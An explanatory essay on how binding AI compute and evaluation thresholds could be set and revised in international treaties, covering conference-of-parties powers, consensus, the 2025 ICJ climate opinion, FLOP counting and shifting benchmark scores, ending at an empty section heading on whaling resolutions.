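# Binding AI thresholds in international agreements and the legal force of conference decisions

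## Treaty thresholds, conferences of the parties and state consent

A treaty that limited advanced AI would probably set numerical thresholds. It might prohibit training runs above a stated amount of computation, or require a safety review once a model passes a stated score on a test of dangerous abilities. Because numbers like these go out of date and treaty texts are slow to change, several older treaties on pollution, shipping and chemical weapons allow their member states to revise technical figures through a quicker procedure than renegotiation. The choice of procedure determines which states a new figure binds.

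Suppose a treaty with 60 parties caps any single training run at 10^25 FLOP. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step, and the total number measures the computation used to train a model. Three years later, developers can train equally capable models with less computation, and 45 of the parties want to lower the cap to 10^24. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would reach the current cap in about 29 days and the proposed one in less than three. Ten parties have no strong view, and five object, including one that is home to several of the largest AI developers. Can the 45 lower the cap, and if so, does the new cap bind the five?

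### How a treaty comes to bind a state

No general rule of international law lets a majority of states legislate for the rest. A treaty binds a state because that state agreed to it, and most of the rules on how states agree stand in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969. (The United States signed that convention and never ratified it, though it accepts much of the content as customary law, the unwritten law that grows out of what states do and regard as obligatory.)

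Negotiators first adopt the text, which fixes the wording without binding any state. At a large conference, adoption takes two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. States then sign. Under some treaties signature alone amounts to consent, but under most large ones it only obliges a state not to defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. Ratification is the formal act of consent, and it usually follows domestic approval. A US president needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present, and in China the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides. The treaty enters into force once it meets the condition set in its text, commonly a number of ratifications, and the states that have ratified it then become parties.

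Years can pass between these steps. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 listed states ratify it. The United States signed it on the day it opened for signature, but the Senate rejected it in 1999, and the treaty is still not in force thirty years after its adoption.

Each of the 60 parties to the hypothetical AI treaty has gone through this process once, for a text that sets the threshold at 10^25. In doing so, the five objectors did not consent to a threshold of 10^24, unless the text also gave somebody the power to change the figure.

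### What a conference of the parties can adopt

A conference of the parties is the regular meeting of all parties to a treaty. Some treaties use a different name, such as the Meeting of the Parties under the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances or the Conference of the States Parties under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Officials attend on instructions from their governments. The proceedings somewhat resemble those of a parliament, but the conference has only the powers that the treaty gives it. Some conferences can do little more than review reports and make recommendations, while others can change what a party must do.

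A new cap could take the form of a decision, a change to an annex or an amendment. A decision is a text that the conference adopts. It can bind parties if an enabling clause in the treaty authorises the conference to set the cap. If the treaty is silent, a party can usually treat the decision as a political undertaking. An annex is a technical attachment that forms part of the treaty. Many treaties have a simpler procedure for changing annexes than for changing articles, often an opt-out procedure under which a change binds every party that does not object in time. An amendment is a formal change to the treaty text and normally binds only the parties that accept it.

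So the outcome depends a good deal on whether the drafters write "10^25" into an article, write it into an annex, or leave it out of the treaty and have the conference set it. If 40 of the 45 supporters get an amendment through their legislatures, the results for the 60 parties would be roughly as follows.

| Route to 10^24 | What the parties have to do | Parties that 10^24 binds |
|---|---|---|
| Decision, with a treaty silent on its force | Adopt it at the conference | Probably none |
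| Decision under an enabling clause that allows a three-quarters vote | Adopt it at the conference, 45 to 5 with ten abstaining or absent | All 60 |
| Change to an annex, with an opt-out procedure | Adopt it at the conference; the five then object in time | 55 |
| Amendment | Adopt it at the conference; 40 parties then ratify, enough for entry into force | 40 |

An opt-out or an amendment leaves different parties under different caps. Many treaties can function this way, but it is more of a problem for training runs, because a developer can rent a data centre abroad and could move large runs to parties where the 10^25 cap still applies.

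### Consensus and unanimity

Many conferences work by consensus, which in treaty practice means adoption without a vote and without formal objection. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines it as "the absence of any formal objection", and under the World Trade Organization's founding agreement only an objection from a member present at the meeting counts. Unanimity is more demanding because every party has to expressly agree.

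With 45 parties in favour of the new cap of 10^24, ten indifferent and five against, unanimity is out of reach, and so is consensus while any of the five objects aloud. But suppose the supporters offer the five an extra two years to comply. The five still dislike the cap and would never vote for it, but they stay silent, and the conference adopts it by consensus. Much of the attraction for governments is that a minister can truthfully report at home that the delegation never voted for the cap.

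When a treaty's parties decide by consensus, one government can block a decision that all the others support. A recent example is the week of talks on autonomous weapons that ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, held under a UN weapons convention that requires consensus. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), campaigners said that most countries supported work toward a new treaty, and they blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. The conference agreed to two more years of talks but did not commit to binding rules.

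Consensus is a way for a conference to adopt a text, and does not by itself make the text legally binding. The two are easy to confuse because a text to which nobody objected looks like an agreement, but a delegate who stays silent has not ratified anything. If the treaty gives the conference no power over the cap, a decision that 60 delegations adopt without objection may have less legal force than one adopted by a contested vote under a treaty clause that grants that power.

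### Consent to a rule and consent to a procedure

Under that enabling clause, the five objectors acquire a duty they argued against. Lawyers usually consider this consistent with the principle of consent because the objectors gave advance consent. They ratified a treaty that lets three quarters of the parties change the cap, and so accepted the results of that procedure, including ones they would not like. Ordinary amendment is based on specific consent, in which a state agrees to each new rule separately. An opt-out procedure has elements of both. A party accepts the procedure when it ratifies and can still refuse a particular result, but if it does nothing, the result binds it.

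The main argument for advance consent is speed. If a legislature takes two years to approve an amendment and the cap needs revising every two or three years, the law will nearly always be one revision behind. A single cap for all parties also prevents developers from moving to another party with a higher one.

Binding conference votes, however, raise a serious concern about democratic control. If the conference lowers a threshold from 10^25 to 10^24, the senators who approved the original figure have not approved the new one, and a government that was outvoted has to impose on its own companies a rule that no one at home chose. A state that expects to lose such votes may decide not to join, and a cap that binds every party is worth little if the main developers' home states are not parties.

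Drafters can narrow the gap by limiting the conference's power. For example, a clause could let three quarters of the parties change one figure, between 10^23 and 10^26, with twelve months' notice and a right to withdraw. Accepting that clause would require far less trust from a state than letting the conference take whatever measures it thinks necessary. The clause would also give the conference no authority to create a new duty, such as a register of AI chips, by presenting it as an adjustment to the cap.

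### AI diplomacy in late 2026

No treaty in force appears to set a compute threshold for AI or an evaluation threshold (a test result above which a duty or prohibition applies). The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) describes as the first binding international treaty on the subject, sets general duties but no such thresholds. Since the first AI safety summit in 2023, governments have mostly produced declarations. AI100, a long-running study of AI's effects on society, judged in a report of 10 November that these had neither legal force nor normative effect, according to Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса*, which cites the Japanese newspaper Yomiuri.

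The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six American technology companies signed in September 2026, is even further from a treaty because no other state took part. It is also voluntary. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the US committee that reviews foreign investment examines the accord's wording. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" implement four layers of controls and audits. A government lawyer would strike both words from an enforceable agreement because nobody can show that a company has broken a commitment worded that way. The companies use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly and work on standards.

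The United States and China now have a channel for discussing AI, but so far it has produced only talks. At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a line of communication for AI incidents and on a regular dialogue, which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's commerce ministry counts a conversation that same month between Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as the first round, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gives 27 November as the date of the next round. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described that round as due later in the month, so there was no outcome to assess yet.

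The expected agenda is related to thresholds. Bessent said beforehand that the two sides would exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary, predicted that they would discuss a common grading of AI risks, starting with what counts as a "major risk", and settle which incidents a government must report and how fast. A shared grading would give the two governments part of the basis for an evaluation threshold, but they would still be a long way from a treaty. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

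Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that none of the written statements from the meeting mention the understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored. International law does not rule out oral agreements between states, but there is no sign that either president meant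 to create a legal obligation. It would also be hard to hold anyone to a promise about "major" military actions when "major" is undefined.

Twenty countries and the European Union, including Germany, Canada, South Africa and Singapore, have called for keeping AI under human control, possibly through a global oversight body. The United States, China and India did not sign, according to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to set up a multilateral framework for AI risks by next year, with independent oversight, as The Brussels Times reported in *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. Koh and Walton (2026) called for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*. Even governments willing to act have difficulty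 settling what to measure. In an interview with Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation described governments that agree AI carries risks but disagree sharply about which ones, above all between richer and poorer countries.

The American position is the hardest to reconcile with any of this. At the UN Security Council in September, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, rejected centralised international control of AI. Trump has declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation", although Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* also reports that he said after his talk with Xi that both leaders want regulations. A conference that could lower a compute cap over an American objection would be close to what Kratsios rejected. Amendment by ratification would leave Washington free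 to keep the old cap, and consensus would give it a veto, so an American government could accept either more easily. But the column in The Indian Express, which proposes agreed capability thresholds that would trigger testing before release, says that in a decade of UN talks on cyber security, consensus worked only when the main adversaries took part, and that it was too slow for a technology that changes every few months.

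## Defining the threshold in computation or test results

Before the 60 parties can lower their cap by any procedure, they have to agree on what it measures. Two honest engineers could apply a ban on training runs above 10^25 FLOP to the same run and disagree about whether the run is legal. The treaty has to settle which operations count, who counts them and when, and what a developer must do on reaching the limit. For an evaluation threshold, the drafters also have to plan for changes to the test.

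### Counting the operations

Nobody counts the operations one by one. A developer or an inspector estimates the total from the hardware:

FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that a training run achieves in practice. Take 16 H100s, the Nvidia chip that several proposals use as a unit of measurement. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers. At 50 percent utilisation, a run of 7.3 days, or 630,720 seconds, gives

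16 × (1.98 × 10^15) × 0.5 × 630,720 ≈ 10^22 FLOP

The example comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Their draft requires approval for training runs above 10^22 FLOP and prohibits runs above 10^24 FLOP. The same 16 chips would take two years to reach the higher threshold.

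The result depends on the assumed utilisation. If it was really 30 percent, the run comes to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and needs no approval. An inspector who knows the number of chips and the dates but has no access to the logs cannot tell what the utilisation was. The number format matters as much. An H100 works about half as fast on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones, so a treaty could reasonably count an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one. The 7.3-day run would then total 5 × 10^21 FLOP. Scher and colleagues prevent this by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher.

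A drafter also has to decide which computation to count toward a model. Developers first pre-train a new model on a very large body of data, then adapt it in post-training, for instance by training it further on selected examples. The MIRI draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training and applies it to any further training of models that existed before the agreement. Many of those models are already public, so governments cannot stop people from using them, but they can try to stop large modifications. A per-run limit also needs a rule on repeated runs, because twelve successive runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP would total more than 10^24 without any one exceeding 10^23.

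The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a much broader count in the technical *Appendixes* of Keep the Future Human, an essay on preventing superintelligence. It includes every computation that could have changed the finished model, including preparing the data. If a small model learned from a larger model's output, the computation used to train the larger one counts too. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^23 FLOP to train a small model on text from an existing model that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The small model appears to stay under the MIRI draft's prohibition, because the draft defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, and generating text does not do that. Aguirre's count gives a total of just over 5 × 10^26 FLOP. His rule is harder to evade, but a developer who used text from another company's model may have no way of knowing how much computation went into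 that model.

### Who measures, and when the duty starts

Under the MIRI draft, a government must send an international technical body the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP before a training run starts, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, is a version for a wider group of states. It counts 30 days without a reply from the agency as approval, although the agency can extend the period. Both versions set the same FLOP limits, but a developer whose application goes unanswered could start training only under the second.

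Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* would first have companies report good-faith estimates every quarter, and later require cryptographic proof from the chips. This proof would reduce arguments about utilisation but would not address undeclared chips, for which the height of the threshold makes a large practical difference.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares ways of finding hidden data centres. Satellites can reliably spot facilities that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s, partly because their cooling equipment is unusual for buildings of that size. A facility with 1,000 H100s can use the kind of chiller found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. At the speed in the worked example, 1,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in 12 days, while 10,000 would need more than three years to reach 10^27. So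 a state that hid 1,000 chips could break a 10^24 limit before anyone noticed, but could not realistically break a 10^27 limit. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But deliberate concealment could make larger sites harder to find, and the paper does not rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

### The limits in published proposals

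Koopmanschap and Barten also collected the limits in eight proposals for international rules, four of which give figures. These four are the MIRI draft, Aguirre's essay, the plan *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues (2025), and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025). The table adds an older draft treaty from Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), with figures from the forum post of the same title. The last row is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, the only one of the six that is law.

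| Proposal or law | Prohibits training above | Lower limit | What the lower limit triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | Regulation |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 FLOP | Report, prior approval and monitoring |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP (disputable, see below) | None | – |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence |
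| Keep the Future Human | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Reporting and registration |
| EU AI Act | No prohibition | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, with extra safety duties |

Two entries differ from the way Koopmanschap and Barten classify them. They list 10^25 as a prohibition in a paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues, which Koopmanschap co-wrote, but the paper mentions 10^25 only as an example of a ceiling that triggers closer scrutiny. They also describe Aguirre's lower limit as a licensing regime, but his text requires companies to report and register runs above 10^25 FLOP, and requires regular permission only for clusters able to perform 10^18 operations a second. If specialists can read the same figure as a ban, a licence or a filing requirement, governments that want to avoid a duty will be able to choose the reading that suits them.

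The prohibitions differ by a factor of a thousand mainly because they serve different purposes. MIRI wants to keep new models below the existing frontier. According to its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded its limit of 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and a run of that size would cost only around a million dollars. Aguirre wants a hard backstop against superintelligence, and leaves less powerful systems mostly to liability law and safety regulation. His starting figure of 10^27 was larger than any training run at the time he wrote, so nobody would have had to give up anything they already had. The higher figure is therefore much easier to negotiate, but it might not prevent anything dangerous. MIRI concedes that even its own, far lower figure is a gamble, since nobody knows how much computation a dangerous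 model requires.

The European figure has a different legal effect. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, passing 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities, whereas EA Crux Project's *Compute Thresholds* describes such thresholds as a simple binary rule. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. It may then argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the argument fails, the provider must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can also designate models below the figure as posing systemic risk.

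Article 51 also lets the Commission change the figure by delegated act, a form of EU legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects, normally within three months. Al Ramiah and colleagues regard this as a model for AI rules because it avoids a full legislative procedure. The Commission can act this way because the member states have handed lawmaking powers to the EU. A conference of the parties has no comparable power unless its treaty provides one.

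### Why a compute figure ages

Developers continue to train equally capable models with less computation by improving algorithms and data. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, a cap that starts at C has to fall to C / r^t after t years to exclude the same abilities. A cap of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to 3.3 × 10^24 after one year if r is 3, or to 1.7 × 10^24 if r is 6. Each further year of delay in lowering the cap would leave it too high by another factor of r.

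The usual source for the 3x figure is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They collected more than 200 results from language models of 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of text prediction. They then fitted a statistical model that separates the gains from larger models and more data from the gains that came with later dates. The computation needed for a fixed score halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This equals 2.8x a year, with an interval of 1.8x to 5.3x.

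Estimates based on a wider range of tests go up to about 6x a year, and MIRI wrote that recent data pointed to a much faster trend than 3x. The essay Keep the Future Human cites a rate of 2.5x for image recognition and concedes that a compute limit would not be useful for very long if that rate held for the most capable systems. None of these studies measured dangerous abilities directly, and the rate for designing a pathogen could easily differ from the rate for predicting the next word of an encyclopedia article.

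An annual rate also hides sudden jumps. According to Scher and colleagues, the transformer, the model design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. A treaty that lowered its cap by a factor of three every January would fall well behind after such an invention. The MIRI draft therefore restricts research on better algorithms as well, which would make the cap last longer but require far more of the parties than a cap alone.

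Faster chips do not change the amount of computation needed for a given ability, but they let a smaller and cheaper cluster supply it, so the same cap applies to more and more people. Governments that limited computer exports by performance had to keep raising their limits for this reason. Better algorithms are a reason to lower an AI cap, but faster chips make a low cap expensive to enforce.

### Is computation the right thing to measure?

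The basic objection to a computation threshold is that computation is only a proxy for ability, which is itself a proxy for danger. A model trained on good data with good methods can outperform one that used ten times the FLOP. Even the MIRI team would prefer to limit abilities directly. They chose computation because a developer can estimate it before a training run starts, whereas nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it exists. If the treaty's purpose is to prevent a dangerous model from existing, a test after training comes too late. This is a good argument for using computation in a prohibition, but a weaker one for using it in a duty to report or to add safeguards before release, because a government can still impose those duties after seeing test results.

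A harder objection is that a cap on training does not limit the gains from computation after training. Recent models often solve difficult problems by working through many steps before they answer, which uses more computation each time but adds nothing to the training total. Keep the Future Human therefore proposes a second limit, of 10^20 operations a second, on the speed at which a model runs. By the essay's rough conversion that is about 100,000 H100s, so it would restrain only the very largest systems. The MIRI draft relies on monitoring the chips, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the trend toward more computation after training could undermine their plan if governments wait too long.

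Critics also call any single figure arbitrary, since nothing special happens to a model at 10^25 FLOP. LawAI, which studies law and AI, replied in comments on a draft California policy report that most characteristics governments regulate vary continuously, and they draw lines anyway. A speed limit of 50 is still useful even though driving at 51 is hardly more dangerous. LawAI accepts that numerical thresholds are especially likely to become obsolete and will need updating.

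A compute limit will also cover some large but harmless models, such as one for self-driving cars. The MIRI draft allows exceptions for such uses, even above the prohibition threshold. But exceptions require someone to judge what is safe, which reduces the certainty that makes a numerical limit attractive.

### What happens to test scores over time

An evaluation threshold avoids the problem of algorithmic progress. If a treaty requires a safety review for any model that can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, the requirement applies whether training used 10^26 FLOP or 10^23. But once most new models score near the top of a test, it can no longer separate a worrying model from a much more worrying one, and a treaty cannot set a higher threshold on the same scale.

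AI scores on a test can rise sharply within months. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5 percent. In September the foundation reported two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. It scored 99.9 percent with a different harness, which used features designed by OpenAI to manage the model's working memory. A treaty duty that began at 80 percent would have applied to GPT-6 Astra only with the second harness.

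OpenAI had good reason to want the higher score, but under a treaty, a company close to the threshold would want a lower one and so prefer the weaker harness. The rules would therefore have to specify which tools the model gets, how many attempts it has and how much computation it may use per task. They would also have to cover models that underperform because nobody tried hard to bring out their abilities. The parties could not publish the test, because developers could then train on it, so most governments would be accepting a duty that depends on questions they have never seen.

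Results also change when the evaluator improves the test. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes in 50 percent of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR originally put GPT-5 at 137 minutes. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which used a larger set of tasks, put the same model at 214 minutes. A correction in March then cut the values of recent models by up to 20 percent, and a full 20 percent cut would bring GPT-5 down to about 171 minutes. METR also regards values above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, so a threshold of 40 hours would be unenforceable for now.

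Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using tests to recalibrate a compute threshold. If a new model matches an earlier model's results using a third of the computation, an expert panel would have grounds to lower the cap. They reject tests as the main trigger because no test covers dangers that nobody has thought of. Combining a compute threshold with tests in this way seems sensible, since a flawed test would lead to a poor recommendation and not directly to a breach of the treaty. Somebody would still need the authority to turn the recommendation into a binding cap.

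### When the test changes and the number stays the same

Suppose the treaty requires approval before the release of any model with a time horizon above three hours. GPT-5 would need no approval under METR's original figure. It would need approval under the January 2026 figure, but might not after the March correction. METR, a private organisation in California, would have changed the legal duties of 60 countries by improving its methods, even though the model and the three-hour limit stayed the same and no state agreed to anything new.

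A treaty can refer to a test as it stood on a certain date or to its current version. If the version is fixed, the parties know what they accepted, but models will eventually score near the maximum or be trained on the test's contents. If the treaty refers to the current version, the measurement stays up to date, but whoever maintains the test can make a duty stricter or looser without a conference decision. The five objectors in the earlier example could fairly say that accepting a procedure for changing the number did not give someone else permission to change what it meant.

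Compute thresholds have the same weakness in a milder form. If a technical body decides that the computation used to generate training text with another model now counts towards the total, some training runs that were legal become illegal, even though the threshold is still 10^25 FLOP. A clause that lets the conference "adjust the threshold" does not obviously cover such a change, and a party that objected would have a good argument that the body had exceeded its powers.

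It is safer to treat the counting rule, the test version, the harness and the scoring method as parts of the threshold, so that changing any of them requires the same procedure as changing the number. Corrections of plain errors could follow a faster procedure. When a test has a new version, the conference could require the evaluator to run a few known models on both versions, and then choose a new figure that keeps those models on the same side of the threshold. On METR's January scale, for example, a limit of four hours would have left GPT-5 outside the duty, as three hours did on the old scale. But GPT-4's value in the same table was only 3.5 minutes, so a conversion that suits one model may not suit another, and the parties would have to decide which models to use as the reference.

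## Whether a conference decision binds when the treaty is silent

If a treaty gives its conference no power over a compute cap, a party probably does not breach the treaty merely by letting a company exceed a cap that the conference adopted by consensus.

The legal effect of a conference decision depends primarily on the treaty under which the conference meets, the International Law Commission (2018) concluded in a study of how later agreements and conduct affect the meaning of treaties. The UN General Assembly elects the Commission's 34 jurists to help codify international law. According to the Commission's commentary, rules of procedure, such as a consensus rule, determine only how the conference adopts decisions.

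Most treaties with a conference give it some general power to make decisions. Under the UN climate convention of 1992, the conference makes "the decisions necessary to promote the effective implementation of the Convention". Similar wording in an AI treaty would be weak support for a binding cap because it is so general, although a government that wanted a cap could argue that the treaty cannot work without a number. When the parties to the climate convention wanted numerical limits on emissions, they negotiated a separate treaty, the Kyoto Protocol, and the limits applied only to states that joined it.

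Still, a decision that creates no new duty can affect what an existing duty means. The Commission therefore rejects the view that non-binding decisions are necessarily just political commitments. This matters to a country with a large AI industry, because a court can make a vague duty much stricter by reading a number into it.

### The two routes in the 2025 climate opinion

The International Court of Justice, the principal court of the United Nations, issued an advisory opinion on climate change on 23 July 2025. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but governments and other courts usually give them great weight. The Court described two ways in which a conference decision can have legal effects.

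One way a conference decision can bind parties is if the treaty itself gives it binding force. The Court's example is a paragraph of the Paris Agreement that obliges parties to provide the information needed to understand their national climate plans, in accordance with one named decision and any relevant later ones. States ratified the duty to provide information and left the conference to work out the details. An AI treaty could contain a similar clause on reports about large training runs.

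The other possibility is that the decision amounts to a subsequent agreement, meaning a later agreement between the parties on how to interpret or apply their treaty. This route is open even if the treaty gives the conference no special power. It depends on Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The Court regards that article as customary law, so the article also applies to states outside the convention.

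Under Article 31, an interpreter reads the words of a treaty in good faith, in their ordinary meaning and context, and in the light of the treaty's purpose. Paragraph 3 also requires the interpreter to take into account any subsequent agreement between the parties on the interpretation or application of the treaty (point (a)) and later practice that establishes such an agreement (point (b)). The Commission's 13 conclusions on these two points form the annex to the UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2018). The conclusions are not a treaty, and the Assembly only took note of them, but the Court relied on the Commission's commentary in its climate opinion.

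A subsequent agreement does not have to be ratified or even legally binding, because the duty still comes from the treaty, which every party has ratified. The decision only shows what the parties take the treaty to mean. A court has to consider it alongside the treaty's wording and purpose, and could in principle read the treaty differently. A decision under an enabling clause has much firmer legal force, because the conference has set the duty and a court only has to apply it.

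### How the Court used the 1.5°C decisions

The parties to the Paris Agreement aim to hold global warming "well below 2°C" above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. A first-time reader would probably take 2°C as the limit and 1.5°C as the ambition.

At Glasgow in 2021, the parties recognised that the effects of climate change would be much smaller at 1.5°C of warming than at 2°C, and resolved to pursue efforts toward the lower figure. In 2023 they repeated this and encouraged every party to submit emission targets in line with 1.5°C. The Court found that these decisions expressed "agreement in substance" on the interpretation of two articles of the Paris Agreement and were therefore subsequent agreements. It concluded that 1.5°C was now the parties' "agreed primary temperature goal". It added that this reading fits the Agreement's requirement to follow the best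 available science.

This precedent is encouraging for AI thresholds because conference decisions changed which of two numbers in a treaty counts as the main one, without any new ratification. But states had already ratified both numbers, and the conference did not introduce a new one, such as 1.2°C. The temperature goal is also collective, so warming of 1.6°C would not by itself show that a particular country broke the treaty, whereas a compute cap is meant to make individual breaches identifiable. A court might therefore ask for stronger evidence of agreement before applying a new figure to a single state.

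Scholars have also criticized the Court's reasoning. Sebastián Rioseco and Tejas Rao, in Columbia Law School's *From Sidelines to Center Stage*, cite Stephen Humphreys's objection that the Court turned a promise to pursue efforts into a primary goal. Humphreys also pointed out that more than 900 climate conference decisions might now count as legally relevant. Rioseco and Rao complain that the Court never explained what "agreement in substance" means. The temperature goal is the only example in the opinion. In the passage on 1.5°C, the judges quote the decisions but do not examine what individual governments said when adopting them.

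Rioseco and Rao warn that consensus decisions may "acquire binding force through judicial interpretation". The opinion makes a slightly weaker claim, that these decisions are material for interpreting a treaty. The difference would matter little to a government that lost a case because of such a decision.

### When a consensus shows agreement

The Commission had already tried to describe the agreement required, which is a common understanding of the treaty that the parties are aware of and accept. Adoption by consensus is not enough to prove such an understanding, because a delegation may stay silent for other reasons, such as not wanting to hold up the rest of a package. The Commission looks at whether the decision addresses the treaty's meaning, how clear and specific the wording is, and whether the parties later apply the treaty that way without challenge. It also notes that parties often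 do not intend their decisions to have any particular legal significance.

The commentary draws on decisions under several existing treaties. In each case below, the conference clarified an expression in its treaty or the treaty's scope.

| Treaty and year of the decision | What was unclear | What the conference decided |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1991 | Which "biological agents" the ban covers | Agents that harm plants and animals, as well as humans |
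| London convention on dumping at sea, 1990 | Whether the treaty covers radioactive waste placed under the seabed | It does, if the waste goes in from the sea |
| Montreal Protocol, 2003 | Who is a "State not party" for one group of chemicals | States that have not accepted two named amendments, with temporary exceptions |
| Basel Convention on hazardous waste, 2011 | Whether "three-fourths" refers to the parties then or now | Three quarters of those that were parties when the conference adopted the amendment |

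The Basel decision affects how many ratifications an amendment needs. Suppose our AI treaty has 60 parties when they adopt an amendment, and 80 a few years later. If the amendment needs ratification by three quarters of the parties at adoption, 45 are enough. If it needs three quarters of the current parties, 60 must ratify. The UN's lawyers preferred to use the current number where a treaty is unclear, but the Basel conference chose the number at adoption. Japan accepted this reading "only in this particular instance" and had that recorded in the meeting's report. A party can thus join a consensus and still limit what others may later infer from its silence. The five objectors to a lower AI cap will make a similar statement if they get good legal advice.

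Some decisions only list options. In 2010 the parties to the World Health Organization's tobacco convention agreed on ways a government could pay for regulating the contents of cigarettes, such as earmarked taxes or licence fees. No party had to use any of them. The Commission infers only that the parties consider these options compatible with the convention. If an AI conference published three acceptable methods for estimating FLOP, its decision would probably have the same effect, so a government that used one of them would have a good defence, but using a different method would not automatically be a breach.

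A government's silence is even weaker evidence of agreement when the figure comes from experts. A joint team of experts reported on the facts of a dispute between Botswana and Namibia over an island in the Chobe River. The International Court of Justice later found that a government's failure to react to the report did not amount to an agreement, because both sides had regarded the experts' work as preparation for a political decision. The same would presumably apply if a technical panel recommended a cap of 10^25 FLOP and no government replied.

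The Institute of International Law's *Status and Functions of the Conferences or Meetings of Parties* (2025) is more cautious than the climate opinion. The Institute, a private association of international lawyers, adopted this resolution the month after the Court gave its opinion. In the Institute's view, a conference decision "may constitute evidence" of a subsequent agreement, and lawyers can identify the decision's legal effects only case by case. This wording leaves room to show that a consensus text did not reflect what the parties thought. The Institute also reminds drafters to consider which powers a conference needs before they finish the treaty. The resolution covers only environmental agreements but leaves open whether its provisions could apply in other fields.

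The Commission and the Institute also exclude conferences that are organs of an international organisation. The Conference of the States Parties under the Chemical Weapons Convention is an example, since it belongs to the organisation that carries out inspections. If an AI treaty set up a similar agency with the conference as its highest body, the Commission's conclusion on conferences would not apply directly. The agency's practice could still help to interpret the treaty, subject to the agency's rules. Anyone who relies on the climate opinion for such a treaty should expect a dispute over whether the comparison holds.

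### Why the whaling resolutions did not bind Japan

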